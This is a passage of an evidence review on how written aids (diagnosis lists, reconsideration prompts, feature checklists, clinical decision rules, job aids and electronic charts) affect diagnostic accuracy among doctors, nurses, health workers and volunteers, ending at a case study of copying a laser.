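Fingerprint examiners start with a suspect's print to compare, but doctors must first think of the possible diagnoses, and they often go wrong because they never consider the right one. Researchers have tested three kinds of written aid on doctors and medical students. Diagnosis lists give possible causes of a symptom such as breathlessness. Prompts to think again direct users to question their reasoning but contain no information about the disease. Feature lists describe what to look for in an image, often with a scale for rating each feature.

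### Lists of possible diagnoses

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray, and had to interpret the results themselves. Some worked without an aid. Others had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The rest did the same but also had an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list came in two versions, each of which included the right diagnosis for three patients and omitted it for the other three.

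| | Final diagnosis correct | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List that omitted the right diagnosis | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

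A list that included the right diagnosis raised students' accuracy by 26 points. With the list, the task was partly to recognise a diagnosis instead of recalling one, though picking from it at random would have been right only 6% of the time. Students with the list ordered about as many tests as those without it, and the tests were equally relevant, so the list probably helped them think of the diagnosis rather than gather better evidence. The experiment included no experts, so we can't tell how much of the gap between students and experts the list closed.

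Experienced doctors may gain less. In a randomised trial at the University of Iowa, seven doctors made a diagnosis and then read aloud a card of possible diagnoses, usually in front of the patient, while seven others worked as usual. The researchers used medical records and phone calls a month later to check the diagnoses of 100 patients. The average error rate was 11.2% for doctors with the cards and 17.8% for those without, but there were only 17 errors, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The trial would have needed 230 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%.

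The cards made doctors consider more possibilities, an average of 6.5 per patient instead of 4.3. But they led to only one correction among 53 patients, when a doctor realised that medication, not kidney failure, had caused a patient's swollen legs. One correction in 53 is about two percentage points, so reading the cards can't explain most of the 6.6-point difference. The doctors may have thought harder because they knew a list was coming, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

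### When the right answer is missing

Students in Berlin scored 43% with a list that omitted the right diagnosis and 49% with no aid. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about seven.

Students given the incomplete list wrote down the right diagnosis for 66% of patients, almost as often as students who had only the prompt. But they chose it as their final answer less often, 43% of the time compared with 53%. If the list did harm, it probably did so after students had thought of the right diagnosis, perhaps by leading them to choose one of its suggestions instead.

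The incomplete list also made students significantly more confident than those without an aid, even though the researchers had warned them that it might omit the right diagnosis. A doctor who is wrong but confident has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

On these averages, a list would do more good than harm if it included the right diagnosis for more than about one patient in five. That standard is easy to meet, but the patients a list harms are those with unlisted diseases, which are likely to be the rare ones that doctors already find hard to think of. A better list could harm these patients more, because users who have found the right answer on it 19 times out of 20 will probably trust it more than the Berlin students trusted theirs and be less willing to look beyond it.

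Any guide that leaves out possible answers has the same problem. If a field guide omits the species its user is looking at, the user can at best reach no answer and may confidently reach a wrong one. Kämmer and colleagues point out that no list can include every relevant diagnosis and that computer aids can also be incomplete or wrong. They cite an earlier study in which incorrect computer advice made doctors less accurate at reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

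### Prompts to think again

In Berlin, writing down and ranking possible diagnoses produced no significant gain, though a general prompt like this is attractive because one card could serve for every disease. A review by AHRQ, a US government agency that funds healthcare research, describes a randomised trial of another general prompt, SLOW, which asked questions such as "what if the opposite is true?" It had no effect on accuracy either.

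*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared two checklists among 40 first-year trainees in emergency or internal medicine and 21 senior trainees in cardiology. Each trainee read 20 ECGs and then checked every reading. One group used a list of questions about bias, such as whether they had stopped looking after finding one problem. Another used a list of six features: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals. A control group received only a general instruction to check carefully.

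The researchers had designed ten of the cases to mislead. In some, the patient's notes suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and in others the ECG showed more than one problem. These cases caused more errors, as intended, but the bias questions did not reduce them significantly. Averaged over all 20 cases, the numbers of errors per ECG were:

| | No checklist | Bias questions | Feature list |
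|---|---|---|---|
| First-year trainees | 1.68 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Senior cardiology trainees | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Neither checklist had a significant effect overall. One reason is that people revised only 97 of 1,220 readings. The revised readings averaged about as many errors afterwards as before (1.86 and 1.87). Sibbald and colleagues argue that aids that rely entirely on what doctors already know have little or no effect on errors. A doctor who doesn't recognise an abnormal rhythm won't recognise it on a second look, and one who feels sure of a reading has little reason to check it carefully.

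Checklists can also make people less accurate. AHRQ describes an experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students easy and difficult written cases. On easy cases, students were less accurate with a checklist than when they relied on intuition. On difficult cases, a list of diagnoses helped but a list of general prompts did not. The result on easy cases makes sense if first impressions of them are usually right, because reconsidering then offers more chances to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

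However, Sibbald and colleagues describe the differences between the two checklists in that experiment as very small and inconsistent. The harm on easy cases also did not appear when 42 trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands read normal ECGs. They were right 64% of the time without a checklist. A week later, they were right 73% of the time with a feature list and 68% with bias questions. They saw the same ECGs both times, so practice may have hidden a small harm from the checklists.

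### Whether checklists help novices more

The evidence that checklists help novices more than experts is thin. AHRQ repeats the claim, and one source for it is *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), which reported that novices "disproportionately benefited" from a list of questions about ECG features. In that study, 16 medical students, 20 residents and eight cardiology fellows each read ten ECGs and then checked their readings against the list. The students corrected an average of 2.6 of their 32.4 errors, the residents 1.6 of 30.5 and the fellows 0.5 of 16.5.

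These differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The students also had about twice as many errors to find as the fellows. Since everyone used the list, we can't tell how many mistakes a second look alone would have caught. Even if the corrections were all due to the list, it closed only about 16% of the gap between the students and the fellows.

In the 2019 experiment, first-year trainees with either checklist made about 14% fewer errors than those without one, while cardiology trainees made slightly more. That would close about a fifth of the gap, but again the difference in benefit between the two groups was not significant. The bias questions also seemed to help first-year trainees as much as the feature list did, although the questions had nothing to do with ECGs. This suggests that the apparent gain came from extra care or chance differences between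 small groups rather than from the lists' content. Novices may well benefit more, but these experiments don't establish that.

### How researchers built the mammography aids

The ECG checklists told users which features to check, but not how to grade them or how much each should count. A research group that included Getty, D'Orsi and Swets tried to supply both for mammograms, the X-ray images that doctors use to look for breast cancer. D’Orsi, Getty and Swets (1992) describe how they chose the features:

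1. They interviewed five expert readers to draw up a first list of features.
2. They used tests of perception to refine it.
3. The experts met to settle the name of each feature and a scale for rating it.
4. The experts rated every feature in 150 mammograms, and a statistical analysis of the ratings determined which features to keep and how much weight each should have.

The perceptual tests described in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) could reveal features that the experts hadn't mentioned. Radiologists compare many pairs of images and rate how alike the two images in each pair look. A computer then uses the ratings to place similar images close together on a kind of map, which may have more than two dimensions, much as one could reconstruct a map of cities from the distances between them. The researchers line up the images along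 each dimension and ask the experts what is changing. If the experts give consistent answers and think the feature is useful for diagnosis, the researchers add it to the list of candidates.

This method produced nine of the 17 features in an aid for an experimental technique that shone light through the breast. Readers of these images had an AUC of about 0.60 without help, close to guessing. A formula applied to their ratings of all 17 features reached about 0.80.

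The group's studies typically started with 30 to 70 candidate features and ended with about a dozen. The finished aid for mammograms consisted of a checklist and a computer program. The checklist had a rating scale for each feature, such as how clearly a mass was visible. The program weighted the ratings and turned them into a probability of cancer, with the weights set so that two features carrying the same information didn't count twice.

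### Whether general radiologists reached specialist level

In the group's first mammography study, which Getty and colleagues published in 1988, six specialists from a university hospital helped build an aid for general radiologists in community hospitals. The images all showed a visible abnormality, and the task was to decide whether it was cancer. Six general radiologists read 118 cases in their usual way. Months later they read them again, rated each feature on the checklist, and saw the program's estimate before making their own judgment. Swets and colleagues give these results:

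| | AUC |
|---|---|
| General radiologists, unaided | 0.81 |
| Program alone, using the general radiologists' ratings | 0.85 |
| General radiologists with the checklist and program | 0.87 |
| Specialists with the checklist | 0.87 |

Swets and colleagues conclude that the aid brought general radiologists up to the level of specialists. The two groups' scores match, but the specialists read different cases. If those cases were harder, the specialists were still the better readers. The specialists also had the checklist, so the study doesn't show how far apart the groups were without it. The study provides good evidence that the general radiologists improved, but weaker evidence that they caught up.

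The aid improved the radiologists' accuracy enough to matter to patients. If they wrongly suspected cancer in 20% of harmless cases, they would catch 67% of cancers without the aid and 80% with it. Alternatively, they could use the aid to cut false alarms from 20% to 8% while still catching 67% of cancers.

D'Orsi and colleagues tested a later version of the aid on six other radiologists and found a smaller gain. Sensitivity rose by about five points when specificity was held at 85%, or specificity rose by about five points when sensitivity was held at 85%. On the more difficult cases, the gain was about 15 points. *Enhancing and evaluating diagnostic accuracy*, which seems to report the same experiment, says that the roughly 150 test cases included normal mammograms and both benign and malignant growths. According to Swets and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.72 on the 56 hardest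 cases but by only 0.02 over the whole set, evidently because the radiologists needed little help with the easier cases.

### Short checklists for melanoma

Dermatologists often examine moles with a dermoscope, a handheld magnifier that typically enlarges the skin about ten times. Experts usually judge the whole pattern of colours and structures, a method called pattern analysis. Researchers have devised short checklists for people with less training.

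The shortest checklist has only three features: asymmetry, an irregular network of pigment, and blue or white structures. In 2004, its developers had six non-experts and one expert examine images of 231 suspicious spots, 77 of which biopsies had shown to be cancer. Everyone made an overall diagnosis using pattern analysis, and the non-experts also applied the checklist. The last column of the table shows the estimated separation, in standard deviations, between readers' impressions of cancers and of harmless spots, based on the same signal detection model as the PERC comparison.

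| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, overall diagnosis | 69.7% | 82.8% | 1.5 |
| Non-experts, three-point checklist | 96.3% | 32.8% | 1.3 |
| Expert, overall diagnosis | 89.6% | 94.2% | 2.8 |

Judging by the separation score, the non-experts seem to have become no better at telling cancers from harmless spots with the checklist, and to have remained far behind the expert. The checklist closed 134% of the gap in sensitivity, which put them above the expert on that measure, but they achieved this by calling two thirds of the harmless spots suspicious.

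The checklist could still be useful for screening. On this set of images, an average non-expert would have missed about 23 cancers without it and three with it, but would have flagged about 77 more harmless spots. Most people would accept a few unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer, as long as a clinic could perform them all. Specificity was much higher, at 71.9%, in a later online test of the same checklist with 150 participants. The 20 who had never used dermoscopy still caught 86.7% of skin cancers.

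Longer checklists showed some sign of a real improvement in a 2005 study by Dolianitis and colleagues, summarised in *Dermoscopy Is More Sensitive Than the Unaided Eye* (Ebell, 2005). Of the 61 participants, 35 were primary care doctors and 16 were trainee dermatologists, but ten were qualified dermatologists. They first judged ordinary photographs of 40 spots. After learning four methods from a CD-ROM, they judged dermoscope images of the same spots once with each method.

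| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 61% | 85% |
| Dermoscope, pattern analysis | 68% | 85% |
| Dermoscope, ABCD rule | 77% | 73–80% |
| Dermoscope, seven-point checklist | 81% | 73–80% |
| Dermoscope, Menzies method | 85% | 73–80% |

Even at the bottom of its specificity range, the Menzies method had a separation of about 1.65, compared with 1.5 for pattern analysis and 1.3 for ordinary photographs, so greater caution doesn't fully explain its advantage. Ebell notes that the study can't distinguish the benefit of the criteria from that of the dermoscope. Comparing the Menzies method with pattern analysis partly avoids this problem, because the doctors used dermoscope images for both. But they saw the same 40 spots repeatedly, so practice may also have helped. The expert in the three-point study did much better than the doctors did with any of these methods,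 catching about 90% of cancers while clearing 94% of harmless spots, though on different images.

Other studies favour pattern analysis. In *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, 40 experienced users judged 108 spots by four methods and did best with pattern analysis. *Pattern analysis, not simplified algorithms, is the most reliable method* (2003) reached the same conclusion about teaching trainee dermatologists. But a further comparison of six methods, by participants with varied experience, found similar AUCs for all six. In that comparison, the Menzies method caught 95% of melanomas but cleared only 25% of harmless spots, which again suggests that much of the difference between these methods is in how cautious they make their users.

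### Whether the gain comes from reading or combining

Of the three kinds of aid, only feature lists with rating scales and a weighted formula brought less specialised doctors close to specialists' accuracy. A list of diagnoses can help a great deal, but only if it includes the correct diagnosis. Prompts to reconsider a diagnosis have shown no reliable benefit.

The mammography results don't show how much of the improvement came from better cue reading. The checklist made radiologists look for every feature, and the program combined their ratings, but nobody tested the general radiologists with the checklist alone. Swets and colleagues describe a related study that comes closer to separating these effects, in which radiologists used magnetic resonance images to judge whether prostate cancer had spread beyond the gland. Five specialists and four general radiologists read different sets of 100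 cases. The table gives their AUCs.

| | Radiologists' own judgment | Formula applied to their feature ratings |
|---|---|---|
| General radiologists | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Specialists | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The specialists gave their own judgment while rating the features, so both of their scores are based on the same reading of the images. The rise from 0.79 to 0.87 must therefore come from combining the feature ratings better. Einhorn's biopsy study showed the same pattern.

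The general radiologists gained more, 0.13, but their own judgments came from an earlier, ordinary reading without the feature list. Their gain may therefore come from reading the features better as well as from combining them better. With the formula, they matched the specialists' own judgment, which closes the whole gap by that comparison. But when a formula combined each group's ratings, the specialists' AUC was still 0.08 higher. If the two sets of cases were equally difficult, this difference reflects how well each group read the features.

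The melanoma checklists also require users to judge the features of a lesion themselves, which people find hard. In the study by Dolianitis and colleagues, agreement between doctors on individual features ranged from 0.21 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even the 40 experienced users agreed poorly on most features, though they agreed better on the diagnosis. They may have reached similar conclusions for different reasons, or relied on something the named features didn't capture.

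The mammography program may also have left out useful information, since the general radiologists did slightly better with its estimate than the program did alone (0.87 against 0.85). These radiologists were already qualified to read X-rays, and each image in the 1988 study contained a clearly visible abnormality. Someone with no medical training would first have to find the abnormality, then rate a dozen features using names and scales that the specialists wrote for other radiologists.

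## Trials and field records of aids used by nurses, health workers and volunteers

In most experiments on written aids, people work through test cases and use the aid because a researcher asked them to. A nurse in an emergency department has other patients waiting and can skip a step or overrule the aid's answer. Trials and field records from ordinary work show how much of an aid's benefit remains under those conditions and whether patients are better off. However, users have usually been trained as well as given the aid, so these studies seldom show the effect of the aid alone.

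### A rule for neck injuries

Ambulance crews usually put a stiff collar on anyone who may have injured their neck in a fall or crash. Fewer than 1% of the patients who are alert and stable have a broken neck, but they may lie strapped down for hours until a doctor has examined them. The Canadian C-Spine Rule allows a nurse to decide on arrival who can do without the collar. It has three steps, which *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients With the Canadian C-Spine Rule* summarises:

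1. The nurse checks for signs of high risk: an age of 65 or over, a dangerous type of accident, or tingling or numbness in the arms or legs. If any of these is present, the collar stays on.
2. The nurse looks for at least one reassuring sign. The accident may have been a simple rear-end collision, or the patient may have walked since, be sitting up, have felt no neck pain at first, or have no tenderness along the middle of the neck. If none of these applies, the collar stays on.
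3. The nurse asks the patient to turn their head 45 degrees to each side. If the patient can do so, the collar comes off.

A nurse can establish most of these facts by asking, and only the tenderness and the head turn require an examination. When researchers tested the rule on 8,283 patients, doctors skipped the head turn for 845 of them, seven of whom had important injuries, according to *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation of the Canadian C-spine rule*. The doctors' figures in the table exclude those 845 patients. The nurses' and paramedics' sensitivity and specificity also appear in *Diagnostic prediction models for spinal fractures*, a review that rates this evidence as very uncertain.

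| Who applied the rule | Important injuries | Injuries caught | Uninjured patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 162 | 99.4% | 45.1% |
| Triage nurses | 42 | 90.2% | 43.9% |
| Paramedics, modified rule | 11 | 90.9% | 66.5% |

The nurses cleared almost as many uninjured patients as the doctors did but missed four injuries. All four were in patients with clear signs of high risk, and all came early in the study, before the nurses were retrained. When the researchers applied the rule to the same patients, they caught every injury. The nurses' errors therefore seem to have come from not following the rule, rather than from a flaw in the rule.

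The paramedics missed one of 11 injuries. Flint (2024), in *EMS Cervical Spine Clearance*, reports that the researchers' own reading of the rule was no more sensitive than the paramedics', so either the rule doesn't cover that kind of patient or the paramedic's findings were wrong. With so few injuries, the paramedics' true sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to almost 100%.

In these studies of accuracy, the nurses had to leave the collars on, but in *A Multicenter Program to Implement the Canadian C-Spine Rule by Emergency Department Triage Nurses* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2018), they could remove them. To be certified, nurses at nine Ontario hospitals attended lectures and practical sessions, took a quiz and then had to assess ten real patients accurately. The 180 certified nurses who took part in the next phase assessed 1,408 patients, of whom 806 had arrived by ambulance in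 collars. The rule cleared 385 of the 806, and the nurses removed the collar from 331, none of whom turned out to have an injury.

This is a good safety record, but the study included only 16 important injuries. Nurses who missed one injury in ten would still catch all 16 about 19% of the time. The participants were also a selected group. The training phase involved 312 nurses, but one hospital withdrew because of compliance problems, and some nurses at other hospitals never completed their ten cases.

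The nurses followed the rule 86% of the time when it allowed them to take a collar off. When it required them to put one on, they followed it for 80% of the patients who had walked in and 54% of those who had come by ambulance without a collar. Patients whose collars the nurses removed spent 3.8 hours in the department, and those who kept them spent 4.9 hours. The second group included the patients at higher risk, so the rule probably accounts for only part of the difference.

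The Ottawa ankle rules depend more on touch, since the user must press on particular bones and judge whether they are tender. In *Can nurses appropriately interpret the Ottawa Ankle Rule?*, nurses and emergency physicians separately assessed 103 patients, 27 of whom had fractures. Each group caught 92% of the fractures, but the nurses cleared only 36% of the patients without fractures, compared with 47% for the physicians. The nurses may have matched the physicians' sensitivity partly by sending more people for X-rays. Agreement between the two groups on the overall result was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.21 for tenderness over the navicular, a bone in the middle of the foot.

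### Randomised trials of care with and without a rule

An accurate rule may still fail to change what doctors do. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, collected 27 trials that randomly assigned patients, clinicians or whole hospitals to care with or without a rule. The trials covered 14 conditions, including these:

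| Suspected condition | Trials | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Streptococcal throat infection | 5 | 14% fewer antibiotic prescriptions |
| Pneumonia | 3 | Fewer antibiotics, with no more bad outcomes |
| Heart-related chest pain | 3 | More early discharges, fewer admissions and less testing, in one trial each |
| Appendicitis | 5 | 32% fewer unnecessary operations, not statistically significant |
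| Serious infection in feverish children | 3 | No clear improvement in care |
| Ankle or foot fracture | 2 | Fewer X-rays in one trial, no significant time saved in the other |
| Neck injury | 1 | Fewer scans, with no missed injuries |
| Head injury | 1 | No reduction in scans |

Most of these effects are modest, and some are uncertain. Sanders and colleagues judged 20 of the 27 trials to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least three respects. Clinicians nearly always knew whether they were using the rule, and knowing this could have affected their decisions apart from the rule's advice.

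Only three trials had the patient's health as their main outcome. In one of them, people with sore throats typically recovered in four days when doctors used a score, and in five when doctors advised delaying antibiotics. The others mostly counted prescriptions, scans or operations. A fall in these numbers is a benefit only if the patients who go without are no worse off, and not every trial checked this carefully. In the French trial of the Ottawa ankle rules, doctors later found three fractures in patients who had not had an X-ray, all in the group treated with the rules. Nobody systematically followed up the other patients, so there may have been more missed fractures.

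How much time a rule saves also depends on how the clinic uses it. In the ankle trial that found no significant time saving, staff applied the rule when patients arrived, but patients it cleared still had the usual clinical assessment. A rule can't shorten a visit much if the patient still has to wait for a doctor.

### Better instructions for malaria tests in Zambia

The users in most of those trials were doctors, so the results provide little evidence about people with much less training. Harvey, Jennings and colleagues (2008), in *Improving community health worker use of malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Zambia*, studied volunteer health workers, only six of whom had used such a test before. The user pricks a patient's finger, transfers blood to the test with a tiny loop, adds drops of a solution, waits 15 minutes and reads the lines that appear.

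One group of 32 volunteers had only the manufacturer's 6.6 by 13 cm leaflet. Another 21 had a poster-sized job aid (step-by-step instructions for a task), which was mostly pictures. A third group of 26 had the job aid and three hours of training, in which they watched a demonstration, practised on one another and were coached. Observers scored each volunteer's third test on a real patient, and the volunteers also read ten test results in photographs. The figures in the first two rows of the table are adjusted for differences in education, age, sex and experience.

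| | Leaflet | Job aid | Job aid and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps performed correctly, out of 16 | 57% | 80% | 92% |
| Photographed results read correctly | 54% | 80% | 93% |
| Wrote the patient's name on the test | 16% | 76% | 77% |
| Filled the loop with blood | 63% | 90% | 73% |
| Prepared the correct finger properly | 26% | 57% | 96% |
| Discarded the used lancet at once | 41% | 62% | 96% |
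| Faint or invalid results read as negative, out of ten photographs | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The study included no experts. If the trained group stands in for them, better instructions closed about two thirds of the gap on both overall measures, and training closed the rest.

The researchers had developed the job aid with 32 other health workers, who watched a demonstration, suggested which steps people would find difficult and commented on a draft. The job aid included a technique missing from the leaflet, holding the fingertip downwards and collecting the blood from below, which health professionals had discovered by trial and error. In Collins's terms this was relational tacit knowledge, which someone could write down once they realised that beginners needed it.

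Rewriting the instructions helped much less with faint and invalid results. A faint line still means malaria, and a test without its control line is invalid whatever else it shows. Both the leaflet and the job aid explained invalid results, but Harvey and colleagues think users easily reduced the explanation to "line means positive, no line means negative". The trainers showed people photographs of each kind of result and quizzed them until they could tell the results apart. This training accounted for 1.4 of the total reduction of two errors.

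The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and 35% of the trained group had finished secondary school, compared with 19% of those with only the job aid and 6% of those with the leaflet. Nobody received training with the leaflet, so we can't tell whether good teaching would have made up for poor instructions. Observers watched all the testing. The skill seems to last. Counihan, Harvey and colleagues (2012), in *Community Health Workers Use Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests (RDTs) Safely and Accurately*, followed 65 trained workers who kept the job aid. The workers performed 87.5% of critical steps correctly after three months and 100% after six and 12 months, though a few still misread faint or invalid results.

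### Charts for a whole consultation

A malaria test is one short task, whereas the charts of the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a programme of the World Health Organization and UNICEF, guide a health worker through an entire consultation with a child under five. The health worker first checks for general danger signs, such as convulsions or being unable to drink, then asks about cough, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems, and then checks for malnutrition.

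The signs in each part lead to a colour-coded classification. Pink means urgent referral to hospital, yellow means treatment at the clinic, and green means care at home. In the charts that South African nurses used in the 2000s, a child with a cough was classified as pink, for severe pneumonia, if the lower chest drew in. Fast breathing alone meant yellow, for pneumonia, and neither sign meant green, for a cough or cold.

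Horwood, Vermaak and colleagues (2009), in *An Evaluation of the Quality of IMCI Assessments*, observed 77 South African nurses during 1,357 consultations. The nurses had taken an 11-day course, on average almost three years earlier. An experienced IMCI instructor re-examined each child to establish the correct classification. The nurses identified only 52 of the 112 children who had a danger sign or a severe classification.

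The nurses did better with mild illness. Among children with a cough, they correctly classified 72% of those with a cough or cold, but 41% of those with pneumonia and 48% of those with severe pneumonia. This is partly because the charts lead a nurse who misses fast breathing to classify the child as having a cold, which is correct only if the child has one.

The reasons for errors varied with the symptom. Of 789 children with a fever, the nurses classified 40% correctly and gave one child a wrong classification. In the other cases, the nurse didn't ask about fever, the parent didn't mention it when asked, or the nurse never made a classification. For cough, 245 of 1,076 children received a wrong classification, more than the 174 who received none. Reminders could help with the omissions, but recognising fast or laboured breathing probably takes practice with sick children.

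Only nine of the 77 nurses checked for the three danger signs in every child. All but one used the charts at some point, but only 40% used them in every consultation. The nurses were being observed, so they may have performed better than usual. *Adherence to the integrated management of childhood illness guidelines in Namibia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda* describes similar gaps in national surveys. In each of the four countries, health workers assessed fewer than 60% of children for all three symptoms of cough, fever and diarrhoea.

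The charts themselves seem fairly clear. In a later South African trial, *Electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*, two experts independently examined the same 12 children and agreed on 94% of classifications. The sample is small, but it suggests that trained people who complete every step usually reach the same answer.

### Electronic versions of the charts

A program on a tablet can prompt the user for each sign and work out the classification. In the South African trial, nurses using electronic charts classified fever correctly in 36% of cases, compared with 67% for nurses using paper charts. They also did worse on cough (75% against 89%), though that difference could be due to chance. Prompts and automatic calculation don't help if users enter the wrong findings, and nurses may need time to get used to a new program.

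A much larger trial in Tanzania had better results. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (2023), Tan, Kavishe and colleagues randomly assigned 40 health facilities to usual care or to ePOCT+, an electronic aid that covers more illnesses than IMCI. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care. A week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual-care group had not recovered or improved, or had needed unplanned hospital care.

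The 23.2% figure covers only consultations in which staff used the program, and they didn't use it for about a quarter of the children. Even if all of those children received an antibiotic, the reduction would be about 34 percentage points, which is still most of the effect.

The facilities also received blood tests for inflammation and anaemia, devices for measuring blood oxygen, and regular mentoring with feedback on their prescribing, so the effect wasn't due to written guidance alone. An earlier Tanzanian trial, *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests*, comes closer to isolating the value of the tests. It randomly assigned feverish children to one of two electronic aids, one based on IMCI and the other a predecessor of ePOCT+ that used extra blood tests. Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 30% of children with the IMCI-based aid and 11% with the other,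 which also reduced treatment failures by 43%. In a separate group receiving routine care, 95% of children received antibiotics. The IMCI-based aid may therefore have greatly reduced prescribing without the extra tests, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

Health workers examined children more thoroughly with ePOCT+ but still skipped many checks. Observers in 18 of the Tanzanian facilities found that staff checked 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs with ePOCT+ and 26% without it, according to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children with suspected infections*. After adjustment for other differences, the gain was about 15 points. The share of antibiotic decisions that were appropriate rose more, from 51% without ePOCT+ to 82% with it. An aid can evidently prevent many unnecessary prescriptions even when users skip much of the examination, but those users may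 still miss the few children who are seriously ill.

Tan and colleagues note that studies of other electronic aids in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda found smaller reductions in antibiotic use or none. They suggest that, besides the tests and mentoring, differences in local diseases and in how closely staff followed the advice could explain this.

### Volunteers who record bumblebees

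Volunteers who record wildlife choose when to take part and often work alone with a guide. In the British project that supplied the photographs for Sharma and colleagues' experiment, most volunteers agreed with an expert on bumblebees that were easy to identify but not on difficult ones. Bumble Bee Watch, a website and app for Canada and the United States, provides a much larger record. Users upload a photograph and select pictures of the features they see, and the program narrows the options by location. An expert then confirms or corrects the identification.

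*Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception of bumble bee identification* analysed 22,159 records from 4,912 users. Users named the right species in 52.8% of the records. Another 9.2% didn't show a bumblebee, and the rest showed bumblebees that users had not identified correctly.

The overall figure understates the users' accuracy. The totals appear to include 4,876 records in which the user had not named a species. When users did name one, they were right 68% of the time. In another 676 records, the experts could only narrow the bee down to two or three species, and almost all of these also counted as errors.

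Accuracy varied enormously between species:

| Species | Reports | Reports that were correct | Bees of this species that users named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-colored | 791 | 92% | 63% |
| Common eastern | 2,994 | 85% | 60% |
| Red-belted | 906 | 47% | 45% |
| Rusty-patched (critically endangered) | 762 | 44% | 97% |
| Sanderson | 127 | 3% | 19% |
| Suckley cuckoo (critically endangered) | 53 | 2% | 100% (one bee) |

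The rusty-patched bumblebee shows why one accuracy figure isn't enough. Users recognised 333 of the 345 they photographed and wrongly gave its name to only about 2% of the other records. But the species is so rare that those mistakes outnumbered the correct reports. Without expert checks, this critically endangered bee would have appeared more than twice as common in the records as it was.

Expert verification is therefore part of the system, and the guide mainly reduces how many corrections experts have to make. Projects with few experts could have them check reports of rare or easily confused species first. Experts can also make mistakes, because they examine a photograph rather than a specimen. They may also misjudge what beginners find hard. In a survey, experts typically rated 15 of 40 species as easy to identify, while users rated none as easy.

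### How much of the gain survives

None of these studies tested the same aid on similar users both in a laboratory and at work, so they give no general figure for how much of a laboratory gain carries over to work. A few compare what happened with what would have happened if everyone had followed the aid. In the Ontario hospitals, nurses removed 86% of the collars that the aid would have allowed them to remove. They had practised on real patients and had permission to act under a formal directive from their hospital's doctors.

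By contrast, a score for feverish children did not reduce antibiotic prescribing in one trial that Sanders and colleagues describe. Following the score would have meant antibiotics for 31% of the children, but doctors who were free to overrule it prescribed them for 42%, the same as doctors without it. In a trial of a chest pain rule, doctors ordered further heart tests for 19 of 66 patients that the rule had classed as low risk. None of the 19 later had a major heart problem, and following the rule would have raised early discharges from 40% to 53%.

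Many clinicians don't use the rules. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* reports that a median of 56% of emergency physicians said they used the Canadian C-Spine Rule. For the Ottawa ankle rules, estimates of use ranged from 0% to 77%, depending on how researchers measured it.

Errors caused by unclear instructions are the easiest to fix, because one improved version can serve every user. In Zambia, rewriting the instructions improved performance by about 25 points. Errors in judging a faint line, a child's breathing or a tender bone come from the user, and reducing them seems to take practice with feedback. Workload, habit and distrust of the aid may be among the reasons nurses leave out questions or doctors overrule sound advice. These studies can't separate those causes, but clearer wording is unlikely to remove them.

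## Case studies and trials of hands-on skill

A malaria test is quick, but building a laser or growing living cells can take days or weeks, and whoever does it must notice when something goes wrong and work out what to change. Two case studies examine physicists' attempts to copy difficult equipment and measurements, and a recent randomised trial tested novices in a biology laboratory.

### Copying a laser

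In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which produced its beam in gas at much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers. Electricity in gas at that pressure tends to arc instead of spreading evenly, so the laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost about £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler of two designs could build another in a few days.

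Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Much had already been written about the laser, and several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but he found nobody who had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. Two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser failed.

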